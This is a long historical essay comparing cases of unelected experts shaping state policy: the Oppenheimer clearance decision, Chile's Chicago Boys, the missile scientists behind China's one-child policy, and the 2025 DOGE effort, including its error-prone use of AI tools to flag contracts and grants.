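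The three-man board agreed that Oppenheimer was loyal but voted two to one against restoring his clearance. On 29 June, a day before his contract was due to expire, the commission also voted against him, four to one. Its majority cited his associations and "fundamental defects" in his character, two of the three matters on which the 1946 Act required an FBI report. The two dissenters, Ward Evans on the board and Henry Smyth on the commission, were the only scientists on either body.

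The Atomic Energy Commission's majority denied that Oppenheimer's advice on the hydrogen bomb had counted against him. This is hard to believe, because the commission had cleared him in 1947, when it already had most of the same information. Since then the country had become much more afraid of Communists, and he had given advice that powerful people disliked.

Hundreds of scientists at Los Alamos signed protests, and many physicists stopped speaking to Teller, but the weapons laboratories went on working. The US government could do without any one physicist, as the Soviet police could do without any one engineer, but it did not need to arrest Oppenheimer. He remained director of a research institute in Princeton and could say what he liked in public. But nuclear policy depended on secrets he could no longer see, so officials could dismiss his views as out of date.

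Other advisers must have noticed that unwelcome advice could count against them years later, though nobody knows how many kept quiet as a result. The effect was not permanent, since Bethe and other opponents of the hydrogen bomb were advising the White House again within four years and helped prepare the way for the partial nuclear test ban of 1963.

On 16 December 2022, Energy Secretary Jennifer Granholm, whose department had inherited the commission's work, voided the 1954 decision because the commission had broken its own rules. She did not rule on whether Oppenheimer, who had died in 1967, should have kept his clearance.

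## The Chicago-trained economists in Chile, 1973–1990

The economists who worked for General Augusto Pinochet ran Chile's finance ministry and central bank, whereas Oppenheimer advised a government that could ignore him. Chileans called them the Chicago Boys because many had studied at the University of Chicago, where Milton Friedman and his colleagues taught that markets usually work best when governments leave them alone. Without winning an election, they changed a country's economy far more than Technocracy Inc. ever did.

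### From a university exchange to "The Brick"

In 1955 the University of Chicago and the Catholic University of Chile agreed to exchange professors and graduate students, with American aid money. According to ProMarket, a University of Chicago publication, 26 Chileans studied at Chicago between 1956 and 1964. An Econlib review points out that officials drafted the exchange in 1954–55, when Pinochet was an obscure army officer, though some later accounts describe it as an American plan to train his ministers. The officials also offered it first to the state-run Universidad de Chile, whose professors were reluctant to have an American partner.

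The graduates returned to Chile and took over the Catholic University's economics school. Valdes (1995), in *Pinochet's Economists*, describes their "sense of mission". They believed economists should bring science and modernity to the rest of society. Saint-Simon had hoped for something similar from his scientists and bankers.

Few politicians wanted what the economists offered. Chile had protected its manufacturers with high tariffs since the 1940s, and they did not want to compete with imports. Sergio de Castro, the group's leading figure, drew up a reform programme for the conservative politician Jorge Alessandri, who rejected it, according to the Online Archive of California's *Inventory of the Chicago Boys and Latin American Market Reformers Collection, 1992-2011*. Arnold Harberger, the Chicago professor who had looked after the students, later said the programme had been "too technocratic"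 even for the traditional Chilean right.

In 1970 Chileans elected a socialist president, Salvador Allende, with 37 per cent of the vote. His government took over banks and factories and printed money to cover its deficit, which reached 23 per cent of national output in 1973. Inflation passed 400 per cent that year. In the first half of 1973, a group of the Chicago Boys expanded the old programme into a 189-page document, so heavy that people called it "El Ladrillo", the Brick. It proposed cutting tariffs, selling state companies and privatising social security.

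The armed forces overthrew Allende on 11 September 1973. By the next morning, the Brick was on the desk of every major figure in the new government, according to an essay on the history site Bunk.

### A general as sponsor

*Milton Friedman in Chile* (Edwards and Montes, 2022) describes how, after the coup, the officers first leaned towards protection and state control, gave senior posts to traditional industrialists, and used the Chicago Boys only as advisers. But the government's gradual approach left inflation at 369 per cent at the end of 1974, and the Chicago Boys had a consistent alternative ready.

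In April 1975 the finance minister, Jorge Cauas, announced a plan for deep cuts in every part of government spending and much slower money creation. Friedman had visited Chile a month earlier and spent 45 minutes urging Pinochet to adopt a "shock treatment" of this kind, so critics have often called the plan his. Edwards and Montes interviewed several Chicago Boys and concluded that the government was already designing it before he arrived. A Chilean magazine had reported the same on 3 April, though one of its founders was a Chicago Boy. The plan needed only Pinochet's approval, because the junta had closed Congress and banned or suspended the political parties.

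Output fell by 13 per cent in 1975. Caputo and Saravia, in *The History of Chile*, blame this partly on the cuts and partly on world markets, where the price of copper, Chile's main export, had halved and the price of oil had quadrupled. The New York Times reported that the government had dismissed 45,000 employees, and even Pinochet admitted that the social cost was greater than he had expected. Inflation was still 84 per cent in 1977, but the economy was growing again, at almost 10 per cent a year.

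De Castro became finance minister at the end of 1976. The average tariff had been 94 per cent in late 1973, and by June 1979 Chile charged 10 per cent on every import except cars. The government sold most of the banks and more than 500 state companies, many of which Allende's government had expropriated. Industrialists fought hard against the tariff cuts, but Chile no longer had a Congress for them to lobby.

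In 1981 the government let its economists replace the state pension system, in which workers' contributions paid for the pensions of people already retired. Under the new system, each worker paid 10 per cent of wages into a personal account, which a private company invested. The armed forces, whose officers ran the government, kept their old pensions.

### How the fixed exchange rate led to the crash

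Inflation was hard to stop because wages and contract payments rose automatically with past prices. In early 1978 the central bank began announcing in advance how much the peso would fall against the dollar, and it deliberately set the fall below current inflation. In June 1979, with inflation at 35 per cent, the government fixed the exchange rate at 39 pesos to the dollar, and it later said this would last "forever".

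If a dollar always costs 39 pesos, a 10-dollar imported shirt will always cost about 390 pesos. Chilean shirtmakers can't charge much more than that, so they have to stop raising their prices. Once everyone expects this, inflation should fall without a recession. Larry Sjaastad, a Chicago professor who often visited Chile, thought this would happen almost at once. It took more than two years, and Chilean inflation stayed above the world rate every month until the policy ended.

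A labour law of 1979 made the delay worse by tying wages to the previous period's inflation. If prices rose 35 per cent last year and 20 per cent this year, workers whose pay rises by 35 per cent can buy about an eighth more than before, and their employer has to pay for this even if they have produced no more. A Chilean shirt that cost 390 pesos, or 10 dollars, in 1979 might soon cost 585 pesos, or 15 dollars, while an imported one still cost 10 dollars. The dollar was also rising against other currencies, and the peso rose with it, by more than 30 per cent against those of Chile's trading partners.

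Chileans therefore bought many more foreign goods and found it harder to sell their own abroad. They covered the gap with foreign loans. In 1981 the gap was 14 per cent of national output according to Caputo and Saravia, and 8 per cent according to Edwards and Montes. Dollar loans looked cheap because interest on peso loans was very high and the government had promised that the exchange rate would never change. Private foreign debt rose from 10.5 per cent of output in 1975 to 41.8 per cent in 1982.

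Officials were not very worried about private borrowing, because the government itself was running a surplus. In January 1980 a senior official of the International Monetary Fund told a meeting in Santiago that private firms could be expected to borrow carefully, since their survival was at stake.

*Good-bye Financial Repression, Hello Financial Crash* (Diaz-Alejandro, 1985) explains why Chile's banks did not borrow or lend carefully. The government had auctioned them on generous credit, apparently with little effort to check whether the buyers knew anything about banking. When one of them, the Banco Osorno, got into trouble in 1977, the authorities rescued it and all its depositors, then warned that they would never do so again. Depositors and foreign lenders seem to have expected more rescues despite the warning, so they had little reason to check what a bank did with their money. The state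 inspectorate did not gain serious powers to check until 1981.

Many banks lent to their own owners. A business group could buy a bank, use its deposits to buy companies, and pledge the companies' shares as security for more loans. The group kept the profit if the companies did well, and the state would probably repay the depositors if they failed. By late 1982 many banks had lent a quarter or more of their resources to affiliated firms. The two largest groups controlled the two largest private banks, the main insurers, and the largest private pension managers.

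In 1981 world interest rates rose, export prices fell and a large Chilean sugar company stopped paying its debts. The authorities took over eight banks and finance companies that November, and foreign lenders became much less willing to lend more. De Castro, who had defended the fixed exchange rate throughout, resigned in April 1982, and on 15 June the government devalued the peso. Within three months a dollar cost 63 pesos, and by January 1983 the official rate was between 74 and 80.

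If a firm had borrowed a million dollars, its debt rose from 39 million pesos at the old exchange rate to at least 74 million, during a slump. Such firms usually earned their income in pesos, and large numbers of them went bankrupt. The banks that had lent them the dollars could not repay their own foreign creditors.

Chile had a severe recession in 1982, but sources differ on how severe. Edwards and Montes put the fall in output that year at 14.1 per cent and unemployment at over 25 per cent, while Caputo and Saravia give 11 per cent and nearly 20 per cent. Some of the difference in unemployment may come from how each source counts people on the government's emergency work programmes.

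In January 1983 the state took control of five banks, liquidated three and placed two more under direct supervision. More than half of the financial system's assets and liabilities came under government control, according to *Transforming Bad Banks into Good Banks*. The government took over the private banks' foreign debts, though it had always said the state was not responsible for them. Diaz-Alejandro thought Chile had found "yet another road to a de facto socialized banking system". Sanhueza (2001), a central bank economist, estimates in *Chilean Banking Crisis of the 1980s* that liquidating 16 institutions cost 10.6 per cent of a year's output, and that buying bad loans from the others cost another 6.7 per cent.

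According to The New Republic's review of Sebastian Edwards's book, critics on the left blame the unregulated banks for the crisis, while Edwards blames the fixed exchange rate, which went against Friedman's own teaching. Both were probably necessary for a crash this severe. Chile had also fixed its currency to the dollar in 1959 and had to devalue in 1962, but the banks did not collapse. The fixed rate of 1979 was more dangerous because firms could borrow almost freely abroad through unsupervised banks.

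### Dismissal and the 1988 vote

Some people had seen the danger. In 1977 Allan Meltzer, an American economist who broadly agreed with Friedman, visited Santiago and recommended a flexible exchange rate. Friedman had warned in 1975 against fixing the rate while inflation was high. But when he returned in November 1981, with the peso clearly overvalued, he neither endorsed nor criticised the policy. Edwards suggests in *Discussion of the History of Chile* that Friedman may have feared a comment from him would start a run on the currency. By then the Chicago Boys had staked so much on their promise to keep the rate fixed that even Friedman, their most famous teacher, could hardly urge them in public to abandon it.

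The failure was too large to hide, even with a censored press, and Chileans began to protest in the streets. "If Chile had been a democracy, the government would have fallen," according to the same New Republic review, excerpted on Bunk. Pinochet stayed in power, and Chile had five finance ministers in the three years after de Castro. Pinochet accused the failed business groups of betraying his good faith, and in 1983 and 1984 the authorities jailed some well-known financiers and former ministers on fraud charges. The ministers had no voters or party of their own to support them. An AI company allied with a head of government might have the same weakness if the government could manage without the company's systems.

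Pinochet wavered over the programme but largely kept it. In February 1985 he appointed Hernán Büchi as finance minister. Büchi had studied at Columbia, which helped because the Chicago label had become an embarrassment, but he surrounded himself with younger Chicago Boys. They let the peso depreciate to keep exports cheap, sold more state companies and eventually returned the rescued banks to private owners, this time under proper supervision. Dismissing the old team had corrected its worst mistakes, but only after the damage was done, and it had given the public no say in the policies that followed.

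Pinochet's constitution required a plebiscite in 1988 on whether he should rule for another eight years. On 5 October about 55 per cent voted No. In December 1989 Büchi, the architect of the recovery, stood for president against Patricio Aylwin, the candidate of the centre-left coalition. He lost heavily, even though the economy grew by more than 10 per cent that year. Many of those votes were surely against the dictatorship rather than against economic policies such as low tariffs.

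### What outlasted Pinochet

Aylwin took office in March 1990 under the constitution that Pinochet had put to a vote in 1980, when there were no electoral rolls and opposition parties were illegal. The constitution made the economists' policies hard to reverse. Nine of the 47 senators were appointed, and some laws needed a four-sevenths majority. Each electoral district elected two members, and the leading list could win both seats only if it got twice as many votes as the next. A right-wing list with a little over a third of the vote could therefore win half the seats, and the government often needed the right's consent. For example, Aylwin raised taxes in 1990 after negotiating with one of the right-wing parties.

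Congress abolished the appointed senators in 2005 and the two-seat districts in 2015. After huge protests in 2019, Chileans elected two successive bodies to write a new constitution. Voters rejected a left-wing draft in 2022 and a right-wing one in 2023, so a heavily amended version of the 1980 text is still in force. By the time of those votes, it was surviving largely because voters disliked the alternatives, so it would be unfair to give Pinochet all the credit or blame.

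The pension system lasted because millions of people came to have savings in their own names. Any government that wanted to reverse it would have had to take those accounts away and also find money for current pensioners. Chile added a tax-funded pension for poorer people in 2008 and a new employer contribution in 2025, but private companies still manage the accounts.

In 1989, after the plebiscite but before leaving office, the Pinochet government passed a law making the central bank autonomous. The Library of Congress' *The Central Bank and Monetary Policy* explains that scholars and politicians had been debating how to preserve economic policy after the military regime and how to keep monetary decisions away from "partisan politicians with a short-term mentality". The bank's board members serve ten-year terms, so a new president cannot simply replace them.

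This looks very much like the losing side limiting what the winner could do, but the outgoing government agreed with the opposition on a balanced first board, and inflation fell from 22 per cent in 1991 to 3.5 per cent in 2001. An elected government might well have chosen the same arrangement, as many did in the 1990s, and Chilean legislators can still change the bank's mandate with enough votes.

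Aylwin's ministers chose much of the continuity themselves, so legal barriers can't fully explain it. His finance minister, Alejandro Foxley, had led the opposition's main economic institute and severely criticised the Chicago Boys, yet he kept the economy open and lowered tariffs further. The political scientist Silva, in *In the Name of Reason*, calls the system that followed a "technocratic democracy". Economists still ran the finance ministry, but voters could now remove the politicians who appointed them.

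### Growth, poverty and the missing opposition

Defenders of the Chicago Boys point to Chile's later growth and fall in poverty. From the mid-1980s to 1997, output grew by about 7 per cent a year. Edwards and Montes note that Chile, Costa Rica and Ecuador each had an income per head of about $3,670 in 1981–85, and that by 2017 Chile's was $24,635, Costa Rica's $17,044 and Ecuador's $11,617. The share of Chileans below the World Bank's poverty line fell from 24 per cent in 1989 to 5 per cent in 2016.

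Most of that fall in poverty happened under elected governments, which also spent more on the poor. The economist Joseph Stiglitz attributes the growth after 1985 to a combination of markets and regulation, and Paul Krugman to favourable conditions abroad and the foreign investment they brought.

Two statistical studies compared Chile with a weighted average of similar countries. *The Influence of Pinochet on the Chilean Miracle* (Escalante 2022) starts its comparison at the 1973 coup and finds that Chilean incomes fell far behind that average for at least fifteen years. The Archbridge Institute, a think tank sympathetic to the reforms, starts in 1982 and finds that Chile's income per head was 30 per cent above the average by 1992.

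The two studies' different starting dates seem to explain much of their disagreement. Escalante's date counts the economic damage of 1973 against Pinochet, who did not cause all of it. Archbridge's study leaves out the 1975 recession and treats the reforms as having begun in earnest in 1982, when the government had already cut tariffs and sold the first 500 companies. Neither study supports the claim that Chile needed a dictator to grow. In a later chapter, Escalante (2025, *Por la Razón o La Fuerza*) credits the boom to limits on government power that elected governments kept reinforcing.

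Critics reply that growth figures leave out how the policies came about. Pinochet's regime killed more than 3,000 people and tortured tens of thousands. Jacobin's *How the Chicago Boys Broke Chile* (2023) argues that the success story whitewashes those crimes and the insecurity many workers lived with afterwards. In August 1976 Orlando Letelier, a former minister under Allende, attacked the Chicago Boys' policies in the American magazine *The Nation*. Three weeks later, agents of Pinochet's secret police killed him with a car bomb in Washington.

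Critics also argue that a free opposition would have exposed the economists' mistakes sooner. This argument is more convincing for the banks than for the exchange rate. An elected government had made a similar exchange-rate mistake in 1959, and foreign business journals were still calling Chile's problems manageable in June 1981. In the case of the banks, opposition economists had noticed that a few groups were accumulating banks and companies, but under censorship and without a Congress, nobody could make a minister answer for it or open an ordinary parliamentary inquiry into whom the banks were lending to.

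## The missile scientists behind China's one-child policy, 1978–2015

When China began limiting couples to one child, a group of missile engineers supplied the forecasts that justified the policy, and very few people in the country had the training or the computers to check them. It can also take decades to be sure that a population forecast is wrong, whereas Chile's fixed exchange rate failed within about three years and the bankruptcies made the failure obvious.

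The name "one-child policy" is a little misleading, because from 1984 most rural couples could have a second child if the first was a girl, and ethnic minorities had looser limits. Even so, *Challenging Myths About China's One-Child Policy* (Whyte, Wang and Cai, 2015) notes that nearly two-thirds of the population would have had only one child if everyone had obeyed the rules of the late 1990s.

### Song Jian and the missile ministry

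During the Cultural Revolution, the decade of upheaval that Mao Zedong began in 1966, Red Guards persecuted China's social scientists, while weapons scientists had some protection. Song Jian, one of the country's leading rocket scientists, had earned advanced degrees in Moscow in military science and in cybernetics, the study of how to control systems. Army officials sent him to a launch site in the Gobi Desert to keep him out of the turmoil, according to the Wall Street Journal's *How China Miscalculated Its Way to a Baby Bust* (2024). He also had a powerful patron in Qian Xuesen, Mao's trusted science adviser.

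Mao died in 1976. The anthropologist Susan Greenhalgh, who wrote *Just One Child* (2008) about the policy's origins, argues that his successors had to embrace science for political reasons. Song could offer them the most prestigious kind of science. His institute belonged to the ministry that built missiles, and it had computers.

Song learned about population mathematics abroad. In 1975 he visited a Dutch university and met the mathematician Geert Jan Olsder, who was applying mathematical models to birth rates after reading warnings that the world's resources were running out. Olsder told the Journal that he and Song met again at a conference in Finland in 1978, though the blog post *Pixie Dust and Overpopulation* doubts that Song attended a conference in Helsinki that year, because the proceedings do not list him.

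The demographer Liang Zhongtang, who later argued against Song's group, gives the following account in *The Background to the Formation of the One-Child Policy* (2009). Song brought a stack of papers on population forecasting home from Europe and gave them to a colleague, Li Guangyuan, who began collecting figures from the statistics bureau and the Ministry of Public Security. In November 1978 Li asked to attend the first national conference on population. The organiser, Liu Zheng, was China's leading demographer and did not understand why an engineer would attend. He let Li listen but gave him none of the conference papers.

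### How the model worked

Control theory is the mathematics of steering a system towards a target. An engineer guiding a missile calculates where it is heading, compares that with where it should go, and adjusts the steering. In Song's version, the number of people at each age took the place of the missile's position, and the average number of children per woman took the place of the steering. In outline, the method had five steps:

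1. Start with the number of people of each age.
2. Move everyone up a year and subtract the people who die.
3. Add the year's births, which depend on how many women are of childbearing age and how many children they are assumed to have.
4. Repeat this for a hundred years, then start again with a different birth rate.
5. Choose a target population and find the birth rate that reaches it.

Demographers elsewhere had been taking the first four steps for decades. The fifth step turned a forecast into a control problem, which the publisher of Song's later book *Population System Control* presents as a different approach from demography.

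Song's group calculated that if women kept having three children each, China would have 4.26 billion people in 2080. The group judged that the best population for that year would be 700 million or less. To reach that level, women would have to average closer to one child than two.

Most of the argument for a one-child limit depended on the target of 700 million people. China had about 980 million people in 1979, and so many of them were young that the population would keep growing for decades even if couples only replaced themselves. The Harvard sociologist Nathan Keyfitz (1982), in *Population and Employment in China*, calculated that replacement-level births from 1980 would produce more than 1.5 billion people by 2075. Anyone who accepted the target therefore had to accept something like a one-child rule. But a "best" population depends on how well people ought to live, what they should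 give up for it, and what farming will be like in a century. The first two are value judgments, and nobody in 1980 could calculate the third.

The 4.26 billion figure depended just as heavily on an assumption. Women need to have about 2.1 children each for one generation to replace the last. At three children each, every generation is about 1.43 times (3 ÷ 2.1) as large as the one before. If a generation takes 25 years, a century contains four. The table starts with 100 babies and compares constant fertility with a gradual fall.

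| Time | Babies if women always have 3 children | Babies if women have 3, then 2.5, then 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 100 |
| 25 years | 143 | 143 |
| 50 years | 204 | 170 |
| 75 years | 292 | 170 |
| 100 years | 416 | 170 |

Multiplying 980 million by 4.16 gives about 4.1 billion, close to the group's figure, though this shortcut ignores age structure, which their computer could handle. The alarming total came mostly from assuming that nothing would change for a century. Even a small change in fertility affects the result. At 2.8 children per woman, roughly the actual rate in 1979, the last number in the middle column would be 316.

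Chinese fertility had just fallen from nearly six children per woman around 1970 to 2.7 or 2.8 at the end of the decade. The same calculation done in 1970, with 5.7 children per woman, would have given more than 5,400 babies, and its assumption of constant fertility would have failed within ten years.

Song's group also ran projections with lower birth rates, and it is reasonable to calculate what would happen if a trend continued. But the scientists told China's leaders that the population would exceed four billion unless the country started limiting births, when it had already been doing so for most of a decade. The "later, longer, fewer" campaign required late marriage, gaps of at least four years between births, and no more than two children in cities or three in the countryside. Whyte and colleagues show that this campaign was already coercive, with officials monitoring women's menstrual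 cycles and harassing women into having abortions. Song's group could reasonably have doubted that fertility would stay low without such pressure, but they had much less reason to think that only a one-child rule could lower it further.

The scientists also assumed in their model that the government could set the birth rate. Fertility fell to 2.28 births per woman in 1980, according to the demographer Ma Yingtong, but rebounded in the next two years. Officials had concentrated on the number of children and neglected the old rules on late marriage, just as a new law made it easier to marry young. The average age at first marriage dropped by about two years, so many couples had their first child sooner. Many families also wanted a son, and under the strict limit some aborted or abandoned daughters. The economic planners Weyl describes had made a similar mistake by not allowing for how businesses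 would adjust to their plans.

### Who decided on one child?

Greenhalgh gives Song the leading role. In *Missile Science, Population Science* (2005), she argues that his defence-science resources and his confidence as an elite scientist allowed him to redefine the population problem, propose a radical solution and persuade China's leaders that it was "the only way out". Her book's publisher goes further, saying that a handful of aerospace engineers "hijacked" the policy.

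Her book describes three rival approaches to population in those years. In March 1979, Liu Zheng's group of statisticians proposed that the state encourage couples to stop at one child, not oppose a second, and forbid a third. Liang, who had taught himself demography and worked at a provincial party school, wanted a two-child limit with late marriage and long gaps between births. Spacing slows growth even when couples have the same number of children, because it lengthens the time between generations, so fewer children are born in any one year. Song's group wanted to limit nearly all couples to one child.

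These proposals were presented in December 1979 at a second national conference, in Chengdu. Liang warned that a one-child rule would lead to an ageing population, a shortage of workers, and families in which one child had two parents and four grandparents to support. According to Sixth Tone's *Pioneer of Two-Child Policy Ignored for Three Decades*, nobody at the conference spoke for or against his proposal. Li Guangyuan then announced that his computer could print a hundred-year forecast in under an hour. "At that time, who had computers?" Liang said to Marketplace (2010). He saw the head of the government's birth-planning office listening to Li with delight.

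In February 1980 the main Beijing newspapers all reported on the forecasts, and in March the *People's Daily* printed an article by Song and three co-authors. Qian Xuesen wrote to Chen Muhua, the vice-premier in charge of birth planning. That September the party published an open letter asking its members to have only one child.

Liang thinks this account gives the scientists too much credit, and that Song's group justified a policy politicians had already chosen. His main evidence is the order of events. In February 1978 the premier, Hua Guofeng, promised to bring annual population growth below 1 per cent within three years. Chen's officials met in June to work out how, and by October the party had approved the formula "one is best, two at most". In January 1979 a national meeting called for economic penalties on couples who had a second child. All this happened before Li's demonstration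 at Chengdu, and the letters of February 1980 suggest that Chen had not heard of Song's work until then.

Liang lost the argument at Chengdu, so he is hardly neutral, but he relies largely on published documents, and his conclusion gives his old opponents a smaller role. Whyte and colleagues also date the leaders' interest in a one-child limit to 1978. They think the leaders wanted faster growth in income per head and found a "scientific-sounding justification" for harsher limits in Song's projections. They add that the record of how the leaders reached the decision is still unclear.

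The dates make it unlikely that Song's group gave the leaders the idea of a one-child policy. Greenhalgh's account is more convincing about 1980, when the leaders could still have settled for one of the milder proposals. A computer forecast from the missile ministry made those proposals look unscientific, and neither Liu nor Liang had comparable equipment or patrons. American officials had also found it useful in 1945 that the most eminent physicists agreed with their plans. Olsder thinks China would have adopted some population policy without his meetings with Song, though perhaps later.

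### Why correction took until 2015

The people who designed the policy meant it to be temporary. The open letter of 1980 said that China could adopt a different policy in 30 years. Tian Xueyuan, who co-wrote with Song and drafted a report for the party leadership that year, recalls that the limit was to last for one generation, 25 years or at most 30. But nobody had to show at the end of that time that the policy was still needed.

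Some leaders tried to soften the one-child policy almost at once. In September 1981 the party's secretariat considered letting all rural couples have two children. That December most provincial party chiefs wanted strict control and none argued for relaxing it, so the leaders dropped the idea. They settled on an exception for rural couples with "real difficulties", which was supposed to cover those whose first child was a girl. The wording was so vague that many local officials ignored the exception for years. In 1983, the worst year, China carried out 20.7 million sterilisations and 14.4 million abortions. The suffering was visible immediately, but according to Liang the leadership blamed the rough manners of local officials rather than the policy.

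Later the government made birth control a condition of promotion. Under the "one-veto rule", an official who missed the birth target could lose a promotion or even a job, however well the local economy was doing. This gave officials equally strong reasons to enforce the policy and to hide births. The hidden births damaged the evidence that might have ended the policy. Liang says the statistics bureau could no longer get reliable figures, so when censuses showed very low fertility, researchers could attribute it to unreported children. The demographer Zeng Yi found in *A Proposal to Allow Two Children and Encourage Later Births* (2012) that most earlier studies had overcorrected for this, and so overestimated both fertility and future population growth.

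The birth-planning commission also produced the main evidence of its own success, the claim that its work had prevented 400 million births. Its researchers drew a straight line through the birth rates of 1950 to 1970 and extended it to 1998, which gave 28.4 births per thousand people. Whyte and colleagues compared this with 16 countries that had similar birth rates in 1970 and no compulsory limits. The average rate in those countries had fallen to 22 by 1998. The commission's study estimated that 338 million births had been prevented since 1970. Officials later raised the number to 400 million and moved the starting date to 1980, which credited the one-child policy with the large fall in birth rates of the 1970s. Demographers still disagree about the true number, but the commission's researchers repeated the error in the 4.26 billion forecast by assuming that birth rates would barely fall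 unless the government forced them down.

Some critics proposed alternatives. In 1984 Liang persuaded the leadership to let Yicheng, a county in Shanxi province, try his two-child plan, and in the 2000 census its birth rate was below the national average. Yicheng still required late marriage and long gaps between births, so the trial didn't show what would happen without restrictions, but it did suggest that allowing a second child would not bring back rapid growth. By 2012 two-child trials covered 8.4 million people and had run for more than twenty years. Zeng had already called for a national two-child policy in *On the Necessity and Feasibility of a Two-Child Soft Landing* (2005). These critics could write papers and run a local trial, but they had no free press or elected parliament to make the commission answer them.

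In March 2013 the government merged the commission into a new health ministry, and that November it announced a partial relaxation of the one-child limit. It ended the limit in 2015, and all couples could have two children from 1 January 2016. *The End of China's One-Child Policy* (Wang, Gu and Cai, 2016) argues that the limit ended at least a decade too late and puts some of the blame on academics who misinformed policymakers. Song had predicted in 2010 that the population would not start shrinking until after 2035, but it started shrinking in 2022.

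### Models that pointed the other way

China might have avoided some of these mistakes by using other population models. Keyfitz warned in 1982 that one-child families would produce a very awkward age structure by about 2040, when the large generation born in the 1960s would need support in old age. In 1985 Greenhalgh and the demographer John Bongaarts published calculations for a policy of two well-spaced children. Whyte and colleagues cite these as evidence that China could have come close to replacement fertility without the one-child rule. Liang reports that even Song's later projections, using the 1982 census, put the population in 2000 at only 1.06 billion under a one-child rule. The official ceiling was 1.2 billion, so there was room for rural couples to have two children.

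Chinese researchers still make projections with fixed birth rates. Zhang Junni calculated in *China's Demographic Situation and Relevant Policy Recommendations* (2025) that if the birth and death rates of 2023 continued, China's population would fall to around 400 million after 2083, less than a tenth of what Song's group had projected for almost the same date. Such projections are useful warnings if other experts can question their assumptions. In 1980 the experts who might have questioned Song's assumptions lacked his computers and his access to the leadership. By the time they had their own computers, a large bureaucracy depended on his conclusions. Independent evaluation of AI developers' claims is meant to close a similar gap between developers and outside experts.

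## The Department of Government Efficiency in the United States, 2025

The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) was a group of technologists and political appointees that President Trump set up in January 2025 to cut spending and modernise federal software. It was not legally a department, because only Congress can create one. Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX and a co-founder of OpenAI, led it until May. DOGE's staff sought access to the computer systems that officials use to do their work, whereas Song Jian's engineers had given Chinese officials a forecast and left them to enforce the policy.

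### Legal basis and staff

Trump signed the founding order, the Federal Register's *Establishing and Implementing the President's "Department of Government Efficiency"* (2025), on his first day back in office. He renamed an existing White House technology office the US DOGE Service and told every agency head to form a DOGE team, typically with a leader, an engineer, a personnel specialist and a lawyer. Agencies had to give the service "full and prompt access" to all unclassified records and computer systems. Formally, the teams only advised, since the order did not change the agency heads' legal powers.

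DOGE's acting administrator later told a court that the service had "no independent statutory basis". It therefore depended on one sponsor, Trump, as much as the Chicago Boys had depended on Pinochet, though Trump had won an election.

DOGE's staff was small for a government with more than two million civilian employees. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, identified 206 people who held DOGE positions in the White House and its offices in *DOGE Information on Personnel and Ethics Activities* (2026). The count excludes people who worked only inside other agencies. At least 128 of the 206 had left by the end of January 2026.

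Some staff of the Department of Government Efficiency came from technology firms. Sahil Lavingia, who reviewed contracts for the Department of Veterans Affairs, had founded a small e-commerce company. Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, who handled cuts at small agencies, were in their twenties and had never worked in government. These men were skilled with software and worked quickly, but they knew very little about what the agencies did.

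### Why access to systems is power

Most federal agencies rely on a Treasury bureau to send their payments. Agency officials approve and certify each payment, and the bureau's computers check it and pass it to the Federal Reserve. A president who wants to stop a certain kind of payment normally needs the cooperation of those officials, who can argue, delay or call a lawyer. Someone who can block payments inside the Treasury's system doesn't need their agreement. Control of personnel and benefits systems gives similar power over who has a job and who gets a pension.

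DOGE gained some access to payment systems at the Treasury, where one of its projects was to flag foreign aid payments for the State Department to review. According to GAO's *Department of Government Efficiency* (2026), one DOGE employee could view and copy data in three payment systems. The Treasury also mistakenly let this employee change data in one of them for about a day. GAO found no sign that the employee changed anything, but the employee sent unencrypted payment data to another agency's DOGE team without approval.

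In early April 2025 the government cancelled more than 1,400 grants from the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), which funds scholarship. The grants were worth over $100 million, and DOGE needed only a spreadsheet and an email account to cancel them. Judge Colleen McMahon describes the process in her ruling, *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities* (McMahon, 2026). Fox sent the notices from an address outside the agency, including those for 1,208 grants in one night. They carried the typed signature of the acting chairman, Michael McDonald, who had let DOGE use his name. The agency's chief information officer told one recipient that its staff "didn't realize it was happening", so they had no chance to refuse.

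The administration may have considered a more drastic use of records held by the Social Security Administration, which pays pensions. *Whistleblower Alleges Social Security Records Targeted in Immigration Push* (Bramwell, 2026) reports a former senior official's claim that the administration discussed listing millions of living people as dead to pressure immigrants to leave. People whom the agency lists as dead can lose their benefits and often their bank accounts. This is one person's allegation about a proposal, but the proposal's appeal is easy to see, because changing database entries could do some of the work of thousands of immigration officers.

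### How DOGE used AI

In February 2025 Trump gave agencies 30 days to review their contracts and grants. The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) had about 76,000 contracts. Lavingia started there on 17 March and wrote an AI tool the next day to sort through them. As ProPublica, which obtained the code, describes it, the tool worked like this:

1. It gave an older OpenAI model roughly the first 2,500 words of a contract.
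2. The model picked out details such as the contract's total value.
3. It judged whether the work directly supported patient care, and labelled contracts that it thought the VA could do without "munchable".
4. Lavingia passed the list to VA staff with the munchable contracts at the top.

The tool flagged more than 2,000 contracts. It valued more than a thousand contracts at $34 million each, though some were worth as little as $35,000. Lavingia had not given the model information on how the department worked or which contracts the law required, and it marked part of the VA's own purchasing system as munchable. Lavingia told ProPublica, "I would never recommend someone run my code and do what it says."

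The VA replied that its staff reviewed contracts several times before cancelling any, and Lavingia said they had corrected the tool's errors. ProPublica found at least two dozen flagged contracts that the department had cancelled, including one to maintain a gene-sequencing machine used in cancer research. It is unclear whether the tool's label led to those cancellations.

The court record from the humanities case is much clearer. NEH staff had already rated their grants for links to "diversity, equity and inclusion" (DEI), which Trump had ordered agencies to stop funding. Fox took the grants they had marked as not applicable and gave ChatGPT a short description of each, asking, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He did not define DEI. ChatGPT answered yes for a history of how the plastics industry influenced building codes and for a project to recover ancient Jewish texts.

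McDonald did not know that ChatGPT had written these explanations, but he could see that some made no sense. He asked Fox to spare grants with no DEI component, adding that "it's your decision". Fox and Cavanaugh refused. So a human reviewed the AI's output and objected, but he had less power than the people using it. Fox had also told him that they were "getting pressure from the top", which Cavanaugh later admitted was only a tactic to speed him up.

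### From $2 trillion to $77.8 million

At a Trump rally in October 2024, Musk said he could cut at least $2 trillion from a federal budget of about $6.8 trillion. The government spent less than $2 trillion that year on everything Congress funds by annual vote, including defence. By January 2025 he was calling $1 trillion a good possibility, and in April he told the cabinet to expect $150 billion in savings in the next fiscal year. On its savings website, which it last updated in January 2026, DOGE claims to have saved $215 billion.

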